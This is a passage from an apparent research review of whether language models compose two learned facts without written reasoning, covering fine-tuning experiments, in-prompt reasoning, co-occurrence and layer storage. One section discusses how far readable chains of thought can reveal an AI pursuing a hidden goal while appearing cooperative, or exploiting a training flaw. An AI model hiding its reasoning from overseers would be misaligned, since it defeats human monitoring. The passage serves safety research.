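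Earlier research on small transformers found that the ratio of single facts to two-hop questions affects whether a model learns to compose or just memorises the answers. In the "Spouses" data this ratio is fixed, because each bridge entity belongs to two single facts and one two-hop fact. Balesni and colleagues concede that this may have put too little pressure on the models to compose. They add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a suitable ratio, and they leave the question to future experiments.

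It is harder to settle whether larger models would also fail. GPT-4o was among the most capable models of 2024, so the failure is not confined to small open models. But the researchers could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, and it oddly scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini even when it could reason in writing. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the service makes new knowledge generalise less well in GPT-4o. If so, its failure when answering without written reasoning is weaker evidence about large models. Newer models are much better at composing facts learned in pretraining, as Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, but that doesn't show whether they could compose the facts about Russ and Hay after the same fine-tuning.

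Finally, fine-tuned facts may differ from pretrained ones. Balesni and colleagues argue that the two are similar because the reversal curse appears both in pretrained models and after fine-tuning. This argument is fairly weak, since two kinds of knowledge can share one defect without sharing all of them. The same researchers also later found that models could compose a new fact with a pretrained one about 20% of the time.

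### From "curse" to caution

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, named the failure the two-hop curse and suggested that it might be a fundamental limit of language models, like the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues also tested nine commercial and open models on real facts, and took the many categories with no correct direct answers as further support. They speculated that when models did succeed, the two facts had probably appeared together in the pretraining data. Latent composition seemed to work only when the facts had appeared together in a training document or a prompt.

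The researchers later attached a notice that key claims in the paper were outdated, and in 2025 they published a revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. It reports the same result for facts in separate documents, with zero direct accuracy and no improvement in loss over chance, but draws a much narrower conclusion. Models had succeeded in composing one new fact with one pretrained fact, which showed that a model can compose facts it never saw together. The revised paper therefore calls language models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning and warns that an artificial experiment can produce failures that are weak evidence about ordinary models. It also warns that tests on real facts can mislead in the opposite direction, because memorised answers can look like composition.

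This change also affects a claim about AI safety. The 2024 version argued that if models can't combine facts silently, they would have to write out any complicated plan where people could read it, and would find it harder to pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The revised paper no longer draws this conclusion. It says that models don't always need to write out their reasoning, that their ability to reason silently depends heavily on how they learned the facts, and that it is still unclear how this ability changes with model size.

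Balesni and colleagues also doubt that trivia questions are a good guide to the cases that matter most for safety. A model working out how to exploit a flaw in its training, for instance, might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, so it wouldn't need to recall them. They recommend testing directly whether AI agents can carry out harmful tasks without a chain of thought.

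## What changes when the two new facts share a training document or a prompt?

Llama 3 8B never correctly answered questions such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" when it had learned the two necessary facts from separate documents. It answered some correctly when both facts appeared in one training document, or when it read both in the prompt without being trained on them. Models tend to combine facts much more successfully when they read them in the prompt than when they learn the same facts through training.

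### One document instead of two

Balesni and colleagues kept the triplets and the 450 demonstrations from their main experiment and changed only how they grouped the single facts into documents. Each document now stated whom a person married and then where the spouse was born. They always used this order because, under the reversal curse, a document that put Showing before Russ would not train the model to get from Russ to Showing.

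For the prompt condition, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, the facts of eleven triplets before the question. One triplet contained the answer and ten were distractors. They drew new distractors for every question and shuffled the facts, so Hay's birthplace could come before Russ's marriage.

| Condition | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Separate documents | One document: "Russ is married to Hay." Another: "Hay was born in Showing." |
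| Same document | "Russ shares a marital bond with Hay. The city which saw the birth of Hay is Showing." |
| Prompt | The facts about Russ and Hay among those of ten other couples, followed by the two-hop question |

Accuracy on direct answers rose above zero in both new conditions. Guessing would be right only about 0.4% of the time when the facts shared a document, so even a modest score there is unlikely to come from guessing. The model could have achieved that score by composing the two facts or by linking Russ directly with Showing.

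The two new conditions differ in training as well as in where the facts appear. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of direct two-hop answers about other couples and the prompted model was not, so extra training on this kind of question can't explain any advantage for the prompt.

### What if other text separates the facts?

Two related facts rarely appear in adjacent sentences in ordinary documents, so Balesni and colleagues tried putting two kinds of filler between the facts, again with Llama 3 8B.

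One kind was harmless details about the couple. The document stated the marriage, then gave Russ's and Hay's heights and mentioned that they go climbing together, and then named Hay's birthplace. Accuracy stayed about the same as without the details.

The other kind consisted of facts about other couples. A document might contain a question about whom Virgin, Russ, View and Just are married to and where those spouses were born. The answer listed all four marriages, then all four birthplaces. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three other triplets in the document, and dropped to chance with ten.

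Distance alone can't explain this difference. In the published examples, the details about climbing put 21 words between the two facts about Russ and Hay, and the three other couples put 20. But the passage about the other couples adds three spouses and three cities that the model could confuse with Hay and Showing. It also never mentions Russ or Hay, whereas the climbing details repeat both names. Either could explain the worse result, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

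Even with ten other triplets in the same document, the loss stayed better than chance, unlike the loss for facts in separate documents. The model had therefore learned something from these documents that didn't show in its accuracy.

### Why facts in a prompt are easier to combine

When both facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't need to retrieve either from its MLP blocks. Attention can read any earlier position at every layer, so the layers in which the model stores its facts no longer matter. Balesni and colleagues think this likely explains their result, but they didn't test it.

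In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small transformer, with three layers and one attention head per layer, combines two facts from its prompt. Every input listed five two-hop chains of arbitrary symbols and ended with the first symbol of one chain. The network had to produce that chain's last symbol. The first hop of a chain always came before the second, though parts of other chains could come between them. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every input, so the network had no lasting facts to memorise.

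If we replace the symbols with names from the "Spouses" saga, the trained network works like this:

1. In the first layer, each item copies the item it follows. The position of "Hay" in the marriage now also records "Russ", and the position of "Showing" also records "Hay".
2. In the second layer, the final token, "Russ", attends to the position that records "Russ". It finds "Hay" there and copies it.
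3. In the third layer, the final token uses "Hay" to search again. It attends to the position that records "Hay" and copies "Showing", which becomes the answer.

Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. The method uses one layer for copying and one for each hop, so a chain of k hops needs k + 1 layers. Theorists had described a design that needs fewer layers, but the network didn't learn it. The MLP blocks contributed almost nothing, since accuracy stayed nearly the same when the researchers skipped them.

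The network learned this method abruptly. By about step 400 of training, it had learned only to choose at random among the five possible end symbols. It could tell an end symbol from a bridge because a bridge appears twice, once at the end of a first hop and once at the start of a second. The first appearance raised the bridge's score and the second lowered it, so the two effects cancelled out. An end symbol appears only once, so nothing lowered its score. At around step 800, accuracy rose sharply, and the network went on to solve the task almost perfectly.

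To explain the sudden change, Guo and colleagues reduced the sequential query to three numbers, α, β and γ, one for the strength of each step. In simplified form, the model is

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

w₁ = S(α, N),  w₂ = S(β·w₁, 2N),  w₃ = S(γ·w₁·w₂, 2N)

L = −log S(ξ·w₃, V)

S gives the share of attention that goes to the right token when it competes with M others. N depends on the length of the input, V is the number of symbols, and ξ is a constant set to 30. Each w measures how much of the needed information gets through one step. At the start of training, all three w values are small, and w₃ depends on the product of the other two. Strengthening one step therefore hardly lowers the loss until the others are also strong. In simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 training steps and then fell sharply as all three parameters rose together.

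### Do full-size models use the prompt this well?

Attention gives a model access to both facts, but the model still has to learn the two lookups. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had not learned them reliably. They gave it short chains with invented names, such as a species that belongs to a genus, which belongs to a family, and asked for the family. The model did well when the prompt contained only the relevant chain, but adding one other chain halved the probability of the right answer across all the topics they tried. It was then about as likely to name the wrong family as the right one, like the small network in its guessing phase. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distracting chains.

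Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on just 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one distracting chain, fixed the problem. The model then gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. The researchers had predicted this because a sequential query should work however many other chains there are. This result suggests that the larger model learned the same method, but the evidence is indirect because another method could also handle more chains.

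Guessing of this kind also matters for the result of Balesni and colleagues. Their prompts contained eleven birthplaces, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 9% of the time. When the facts are in the prompt, a score therefore has to be clearly above 9% to show that the model combined them.

Larger studies of facts in the prompt disagree widely:

- *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off, using real facts from Wikidata. With the facts in the prompt, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three hops. When they had to rely on memory, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every single fact.
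- *Physics of Language Models* used a much simpler test of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three linked people born in the same year, and the last asked the question. Even among models with 8 billion parameters that had trained on a trillion tokens, none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Transformers of that size did best, at about 50%, and 500 tokens of unrelated text before the task removed most of their advantage. Different wordings and answer formats made no real difference.

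The gap between these results is too large to be noise. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the results don't show which difference matters most. But the second result shows that a transformer can have every fact in its prompt and still fail, even after substantial pretraining. Models acquire the ability to combine facts from a prompt during training. The 1,000 prompts that were enough for Llama 2 7B suggest that a model can acquire this ability with little training once it is close to having it.

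*ImplicitHop* also shows that models are worse at composing facts they must recall from memory than facts given in the prompt, even when they learned those facts in pretraining. It can't show how much fine-tuning adds to this difficulty, because its facts were not new to the models.

### Teaching the same facts both ways

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports figures for invented facts. The researchers first trained a model to memorise facts of the form "A is the mother of B", then introduced facts of the form "B is educated at C". No training sequence contained both A and C. They tested the model by asking where A's child was educated.

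With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 95% of these questions correctly. After training, it answered 14% correctly with 0, 5, 10 or 15 earlier passes to memorise the mothers, and 36% with 20.

The paper presents this rise as evidence that deeper memorisation helps a model to reason. A single jump after four identical scores is weak support for this, and when the model had to choose from a list of options, its accuracy did not rise, staying at 16% between 15 and 20 passes. The 14% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a model would do by just naming a school that appears often in the facts. The 14% doesn't necessarily conflict with the zero that Balesni and colleagues found for facts in separate documents.

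The gap was even larger on reversed questions, where accuracy was 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% when the original facts came directly before the question. Yet the same paper's own training method could beat the prompt on simple recall. The model assigned higher probabilities to trained facts than to facts in the prompt, and it was less likely to bring up the trained facts in reply to unrelated questions. A fine-tuned model can therefore recall a fact reliably and still be unable to use it in a new combination.

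This comparison favors the prompt, which contained only the two facts needed. A fine-tuned model has to find those two among everything else it has learned. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed most of this advantage. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, on a set of documents, and separately put the whole set in the untuned model's prompt. For the largest sets, they put only one document in eight in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and a very long prompt made the model perform worse.

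In one of their tests, each of 69 training texts contained both premises of a syllogism in nonsense words, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The model then had to choose which of six statements gave the relation between troff and yomp. Fine-tuning on these texts raised its accuracy above chance, as one would expect if sharing a document helps, but its accuracy was much higher when it read the same texts in the prompt.

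Lampinen and colleagues suspect that simple word patterns explain part of the success after fine-tuning. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" just because it has learned to associate the words. This shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, such as those that say "some" instead of "all". The order of the premises may also have contributed. In the troff example, the second hop comes before the first, an order that Balesni and colleagues avoided.

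Gemini answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments almost perfectly when the entire dataset was in its prompt, but got almost none right after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had been correct completions in training, regardless of the question.

The gap was smaller on a more realistic benchmark. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about them. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and syllogisms, but fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals too. This may be because the articles give several facts about each category, which can offer another way to the answer. When training gave only a category's parent category, the prompt hardly helped,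 and questions about that category remained hard under both methods.

These experiments used a single model, and the nonsense words may have made its task harder. In preliminary tests, the model was worse at using nonsense names in the prompt than celebrities' names. Since fine-tuning makes nonsense words more familiar, Lampinen and colleagues think they probably underestimated the advantage of the prompt.

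*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) used less artificial questions and also found that training on new text does little for composition. It tested several ways of giving models new information on two sets of questions that require more than one fact to answer. Models trained further on plain text did only marginally better than the original models.

The encyclopedia benchmark provides some separate evidence that grouping facts into documents matters. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on each sentence of the articles separately, plain fine-tuning performed worse. Splitting the articles helped only after they added inferences written by a model that had the articles in its prompt. These inferences stated connections that the fine-tuned model would otherwise have had to pick up from neighbouring sentences.

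## Does a shared document teach composition or a direct association?

The evidence suggests a direct association but does not settle the question. When one document states that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, "Russ" is in the model's context as it learns to predict "Showing", so training can link the two names without using Hay. The same document might instead teach the model to connect Russ to Showing through Hay. Either would explain why Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions when the facts shared a document and none when they didn't.

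### What each document trains

At the last word of the shared document, training raises

p(Showing | "Russ's spouse is Hay. Hay was born in")

With separate documents, it raises these two probabilities instead:

p(Hay | "Russ's spouse is")

p(Showing | "Hay was born in")

The two-hop question tests p(Showing | "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), where the context contains Russ but not Hay. Neither shared nor separate documents train exactly this probability, but only the shared document trains the model to predict Showing when Russ is in the context.

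Since Hay is enough to predict Showing, it may seem odd that the model would use Russ at all. A toy model shows why it might. Suppose each name in the context adds a fixed amount to a city's score, and a softmax turns the scores of 243 cities into probabilities. Let w_Russ and w_Hay be the amounts that the two names add to Showing's score. Both names are present in the shared document, so the loss L pushes equally on both:

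∂L/∂w_Russ = ∂L/∂w_Hay = −(1 − p(Showing))

The two weights start at zero and grow at the same rate. If training stops when Showing has a probability of 99%, its score is about 10.1 higher than every other city's, and half of that difference comes from Russ. Russ alone then gives Showing a probability of about 39%, far higher than any other city's. With separate documents, Russ never appears when the model predicts Showing, so Russ's weight stays at zero and Russ alone gives Showing a probability of 1 in 243, or 0.4%.

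A transformer is far more flexible than the toy model and has presumably learned in pretraining that a birthplace depends on the person born there, so it may rely almost entirely on Hay. The toy model shows only that a direct link can form as a by-product of ordinary training.

Balesni and colleagues similarly speculate that a shared document makes the first name directly predictive of the answer. But they also describe the shared-document result as latent two-hop reasoning. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a direct link from Russ to Showing would let the model answer without two-hop reasoning.

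Composition is still possible. When the model processes "Hay" in the second sentence, attention can add the information that Hay is Russ's spouse to the hidden state at that name. Training then links this state to Showing. If the phrase "Russ's spouse" later produces a similar state, the model could reach Showing through it. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether this happens.

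### What the distractors and the order of the facts tell us

Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed when details about the couple's heights and climbing trips separated the two facts. Both explanations predict this, because Russ, Hay and Showing still share a document.

Facts about other couples lowered accuracy, which a direct association explains more simply than composition does. In a document about four couples, the model predicts all four birthplaces with all four first names in its context. Russ therefore becomes associated with the other three cities as well as with Showing, and with ten other couples his association with Showing is even weaker. Composition can also explain the drop if the extra names make the chain harder for the model to follow. But the model could still learn each marriage and each birthplace from these documents, so this explanation also has to assume that the model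 learns to compose only when the document keeps the chain easy to follow.

With ten other couples, only the loss stayed better than chance. Balesni and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning, but a weak direct association would lower the loss in the same way.

The "Spouses" documents also make a direct link unusually useful. Each document about a couple names only one city, so a model that links Russ with that city can answer correctly without using the words "spouse" and "born". If the documents also named the city where Hay works, Russ would be linked to two cities, and the model would have to use the relation to choose between them.

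Reversing the order of the two facts could provide a better test. In the document "Hay was born in Showing. Russ's spouse is Hay", the model predicts Showing before Russ appears. Training then raises p(Showing | "Hay was born in"), as a separate document would, and creates no direct link from Russ to Showing. Composition might well survive the change, because each fact keeps its own direction and the two still share a document. Balesni and colleagues did not compare the two orders, so the need for logical order is a prediction they did not test.

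### Word links and usable facts

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that a model can learn even a single fact as little more than a link between words. (They are not the team that trained a small transformer on arbitrary symbols.) Their "co-occurrence" is between the two entities in a single fact, such as a country and its capital, rather than between Russ and Showing.

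They invented 20 countries, each with a capital that is famous for an animal. The capital of Andoria is Copperton, for instance, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then wrote two sets of training texts:

- **Narrative** texts state each fact outright in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."
- **Referencing** texts leave the reader to work the fact out. One lists four cities with their colours, including Copperton in green, and then says that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. Others are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

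Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, an open Google model, on each set. They tested the models with five worked examples in the prompt and no chain of thought. A reverse question gives the animal and asks for the city, or gives the city and asks for the country.

| Model and training text | Simple questions | Reverse questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Narrative | 100% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
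| Llama 3 8B, Referencing | 100% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Narrative | 100% | 49.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B, Referencing | 95.0% | 92.5% | 81.2% |

The larger Llama 3 70B scored only 35.0% on two-hop questions after Narrative training, so size did not help. The low scores on reverse questions are surprising because many Narrative sentences put the city before the country.

Zhang and colleagues also compared probabilities directly, using two ratios:

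comparison = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same words)

negation = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

After Narrative training, the comparison ratio was high, but the negation ratio was close to 1. The models gave Copperton about the same probability whether the sentence used "is" or "is not", as expected if they had mainly learned to associate the words. After Referencing training, both ratios were clearly above 1. By analogy, a document that mentions both Russ and Showing would probably also create an association between those words.

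A direct association can't explain the two-hop score of 92.5%, because each passage concerns a single fact and no passage links Andoria with the lion. Even the 38.8% after Narrative training is well above the 5% expected from picking one of 20 animals at random. These scores conflict with the chance-level results of Balesni and colleagues, but the experiments differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues used far fewer facts, allowed up to 20 passes through the data, and used familiar animals as answers.

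They argue that Referencing texts have an advantage because these texts remove the statistical link between country and capital. That is true within one passage, where Andoria appears with four cities equally often. It is less true across the whole set, because the three wrong cities in each passage are random, while the correct city, Copperton, appears in every passage about Andoria.

The training signal suggests another explanation. In the passage about colours, training raises

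p(green | the colours of four cities, "The capital city of Andoria is colored in")

To predict "green", the model has to recall Copperton without writing it, and then use it to find the colour. It therefore gets practice at using a recalled city as an unnamed intermediate step, which is what a two-hop question requires. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of weaker co-occurrence.

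### Where the two kinds of learning were found

To find where the models stored what they had learned, Zhang and colleagues reset layers to their values before fine-tuning, first from the bottom up and then from the top down, and checked which scores fell. After Narrative training, simple questions depended mostly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third. After Referencing training, both kinds of question depended on the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues concluded that word links form mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

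This led to a remedy called active forgetting. The researchers train the model on plain Narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and then train it again on the same text. The reset removes most of the word links, so the loss rises again and the lower layers have more to learn in the second round. For Llama 3 8B, two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, it rose from 61.3% to 66.2%.

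Rewriting the text worked better. Referencing versions of the same Wikipedia facts brought multi-hop accuracy to 74.6%, compared with 27.4% before any fine-tuning.

Training only the lowest ten layers from the start gave no clear benefit, with scores of 40.5% on the invented two-hop questions and 59.6% on the real ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that word links form in the lower layers when no other layers can change. If so, the division between layers is a tendency of ordinary fine-tuning, and no layer is reserved for facts.

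A more recent study suggests another explanation for the Narrative failures, although it did not repeat the experiment. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed that a model can learn a fact but be unable to retrieve it when the wording changes. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw the facts only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies on identical statements about new countries.

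Both copies completed those statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. The names of the new countries and capitals had appeared together equally often for both copies, so co-occurrence can't explain the difference. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the copy that had seen only statements. Earlier practice helped even when its capitals were wrong, raising average accuracy on the list form and a similar one from 1.2% to 68.1%.

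Some of the benefit of Referencing texts may therefore come from their multiple-choice questions, which give the model practice in retrieving facts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on Narrative texts answered every simple question correctly. Jang and colleagues also compared prompts that ask for one fact at a time, so the retrieval weakness they found could contribute to two-hop failures, but their result doesn't show how much.

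### Co-occurrence in pretraining text

Observational studies have long linked co-occurrence in pretraining text with correct factual answers. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts recall. These correlations don't show whether the shared documents cause the learning, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways.

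Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the cause by changing the training text. They used the 1 and 7 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, the successor to the fully open OLMo model. They found points early in pretraining when the model had just learned certain facts, such as the capital of France. Then they went back to an earlier snapshot and repeated that stretch of training with different documents.

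One version of the experiment replaced every document in the stretch of training data that mentioned both the subject and the object of a target fact, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped learning completely, although this meant changing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Moving documents with both names into an earlier stretch made the model learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

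Co-occurrence helps a model learn facts, but it isn't the only source of accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues left documents in earlier stretches unchanged, so the remaining accuracy could come from those. They also mention that the model might connect the two names through a chain of facts in different documents, which would be composition. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

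*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model on facts that it got wrong in English but might learn from Persian text. When the researchers removed only the Persian sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact, accuracy in Persian was 30.1%. When they removed every sentence containing the subject, accuracy fell to 24.4%, close to the English base model's 24.1%. They suspect that the model had linked subjects and objects that appeared in different sentences of the same document. If so, a model can form direct links across sentences in natural text, as a link between Russ and Showing would require.

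### Changing only the second fact

An experimenter could distinguish composition from a direct link by changing the second fact after training. They would first train the model on shared documents and keep the couples whose two-hop questions it answers correctly. For one such couple, Russ and Hay, new documents would then teach the model that Hay was born in Active rather than Showing, without mentioning Russ. Once the model answers "Active" when asked where Hay was born, the experimenter would ask again where Russ's spouse was born. A model that composes the two facts should answer "Active", while one that relies on a direct link should still answer "Showing".

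A model that composes should now output "Active", and one that relies on a direct link should still output "Showing". "Active" would be strong evidence for composition, because no document has linked that city with Russ. "Showing" would be weaker evidence for a direct link, because the second round of training might leave an old copy of Hay's birthplace in the layers the second hop uses. The model could then compose and still give the outdated answer. Activation patching could help distinguish these cases. If replacing the hidden state for "Russ's spouse" with the state for another person changed the answer to that person's birthplace, the model would be using the bridge.

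Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on facts from pretraining. They used 3,000 chains of two to four facts, two models (GPT-J 6B and Llama 2 7B) and three methods for editing facts. In their example, an edit changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. The model's answer to which continent will host the Games should then change from Asia to Europe.

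Each chain's question was asked in three wordings. Depending on the model and editing method, in 15% to 24% of the chains the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly but still gave the old answer to at least one wording. In 9% to 23%, it gave the new answer to at least one wording, as composition predicts. Wrong answers other than the old one were more common than either.

The old answer persisted more often when the first entity and the final answer frequently appeared together in Wikipedia. This suggests a direct link between the two rather than an old copy of an intermediate fact, though well-known facts may also be harder to edit. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model was less likely to adopt a new answer from its prompt when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training.

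The edits could change any fact in the chain, and the original facts came from pretraining, so we can't tell from these results what Llama 3 8B learned from the documents about Russ and Hay. Balesni and colleagues did not edit their facts after training.

Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the direct links in chains whose first entity and final answer appeared together more than ten times. They set to zero the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers. The share of chains for which the model still gave the old answer fell from 31% to 21% in the best case and by only half a percentage point in the worst. The share with at least one correct new answer rose by less than three percentage points in the best case and fell slightly in one case. Weakening the direct link therefore rarely enabled the model to reach the new answer through the bridge entity.

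## What happens when only one of the two facts is new?

A model can sometimes compose a newly fine-tuned fact with one it learned in pretraining. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of such two-hop questions correctly without chain of thought, but none when both facts were new and came from separate documents. No document links the first entity to the answer, so a direct association between them can't explain the 20% result, though it might explain the model's success when both new facts appeared in the same document.

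### Invented people and real things

Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, each tying fictional people to real things of one kind, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the programming language Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, with three runs per set, and then asked about two to four properties of the real things, such as the release year of Nadia's favourite language. The fine-tuning data never mentioned these properties. Across the 63 kinds of question, the average scores were:

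| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New first hop (Nadia's favourite language) | over 99% |
| Pretrained second hop (Scala's release year) | about 65% |
| Both hops, direct answer | about 20% |

The realistic maximum for the two-hop questions is therefore about 65%. If all the model's correct two-hop answers came from second hops it knew, it composed roughly 31% of the pairs it could have (20 divided by 65). These averages may hide large differences between kinds of question, like the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES.

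Even without a shortcut, the model could guess, for instance by naming a common year. As in the "Spouses" experiment, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on random ones. This time, the loss was much lower on the right answers.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeated the test with 18 sets and 1,380 questions. It also scored the models before fine-tuning, when any right answer about Nadia had to be a guess. Llama 3 8B rose from 8% to 17%, so guessing could account for nearly half of its final score. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 9% to 11%, which is weak evidence that it composed anything. Both models answered about two thirds of the questions correctly when the questions named the real thing.

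Two other differences weaken the comparison with the "Spouses" experiment. Each semi-synthetic run taught about 20 facts, while the "Spouses" data contained 1,386 single facts. Balesni and colleagues don't list the number of facts among the differences in training that they ruled out as explanations. The bridge entity also differs, since Llama knew Scala from pretraining but not Hay. The model's success might therefore depend on a familiar bridge entity as much as on a second fact from pretraining.

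### A new first hop and a new second hop

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, had already used a similar design, and they tested both positions for the new fact:

| New fact | Fine-tuning text | Pretrained fact | Test prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | John Doe lives in Tokyo | People in Tokyo speak Japanese | The people in the city John Doe is from speak | Japanese |
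| Second hop | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | Senso-ji temple is in Tokyo | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is | John Doe |

Each test paired 20 invented people with 20 cities. Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. The top answer has rank 0, and guessing gives an average rank of 9.5. After eight passes through the new facts, OLMo 7B always ranked the right language first. The right mayor had an average rank of 1.80, still far better than guessing.

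These results look much stronger than the 20% for Llama 3 8B, but the test was easier. OLMo only had to rank Japanese above 19 other languages, and every bridge was a famous city. Balesni and colleagues urge caution because the bridges were all famous cities, and their own sets cover many kinds of things for the same reason.

Feng and colleagues explain composition through three groups of components, where a component is an attention head or MLP block at one layer and one token position:

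- **Informative components** store the new fact as changes to their weights.
- **Upstream components** process the prompt so that the informative components can retrieve the fact.
- **Downstream components** turn the retrieved information into the answer.

When the new fact is where John Doe lives, the informative components produce Tokyo and the downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. When the new fact is who the mayor is, the upstream components map the temple to Tokyo and the informative components produce John Doe.

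To find these groups, the researchers asked how replacing part of the original model would change R, the log-probability of the right answer's first token. For a component C with input z, output y and weights W, the scores are

informative score = R[W ← W′] − R

downstream score = R[y ← f(z′, W)] − R

upstream score = (importance of C with fine-tuned later layers) − (importance of C with original later layers)

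The arrow means "replace with", f is the component's computation, and a prime marks a value from the fine-tuned model. The informative score tests whether one component's new weights alone make the answer more probable. The downstream score keeps the old weights but supplies the input that the component receives in the fine-tuned model. For the upstream score, importance is the drop in R when the component's average output replaces its actual one. Feng and colleagues estimated all three scores from gradients because making every replacement separately would take too long.

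When the first hop was new, the important weight changes were in the MLP blocks of early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. When the second hop was new, they were in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt. One would expect this order if the model performs the two hops in sequence. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports that models retrieve fine-tuned facts in two places, at the tokens that name an entity and at the last token before the answer. In some cases either place was enough, and in others the model needed both.

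### The same fact in different layers

Feng and colleagues then froze part of OLMo during fine-tuning, so that the new facts could only go into the remaining layers. The average ranks on the two-hop tests were (lower is better):

| Frozen layers | New first hop | New second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

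OLMo recalled every fact, whichever layers fine-tuning could change, but where it stored a fact largely determined which two-hop questions it could answer. A new first-hop fact had to be stored in the first 24 layers, and a new second-hop fact in the last eight.

Freezing the first 24 layers during training improved composition through a new second hop, lowering the average rank from 1.80 to 0.50. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to rely more on the earlier layers. When Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and then restored the first 24 to their original weights, the average rank for recalling where people live rose from 0 to 5.10, while restoring the last eight left it at 0. Freezing the earlier layers presumably forces the model to store the whole fact in the later layers, where a second hop can use it.

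This result suggests another explanation for the failed experiment in which Balesni and colleagues stored birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, above the marriages. The birthplaces may still have been too low in the network, because in OLMo, which also has 32 layers, a second hop was most useful above that range. Llama may divide its layers differently, but training the birthplaces into the last eight layers would test this explanation.

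### Why the order of training matters

The downstream components must have learned to use facts like John Doe's home before fine-tuning began. Feng and colleagues propose that they learn this in pretraining, when a model trains on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned where someone lives and then trains on a sentence that gives the language people speak in that person's city. It can memorise the sentence or learn to produce the language from the stored city. If it trains on the sentence about the language first, it has no stored city to use and can only memorise the sentence.

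The researchers tested this with an invented rule. They assigned each of 20 cities a random animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for each of 80 people, with the facts first, the implications first, or both mixed together. They then trained it on only the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested whether it could give their animals.

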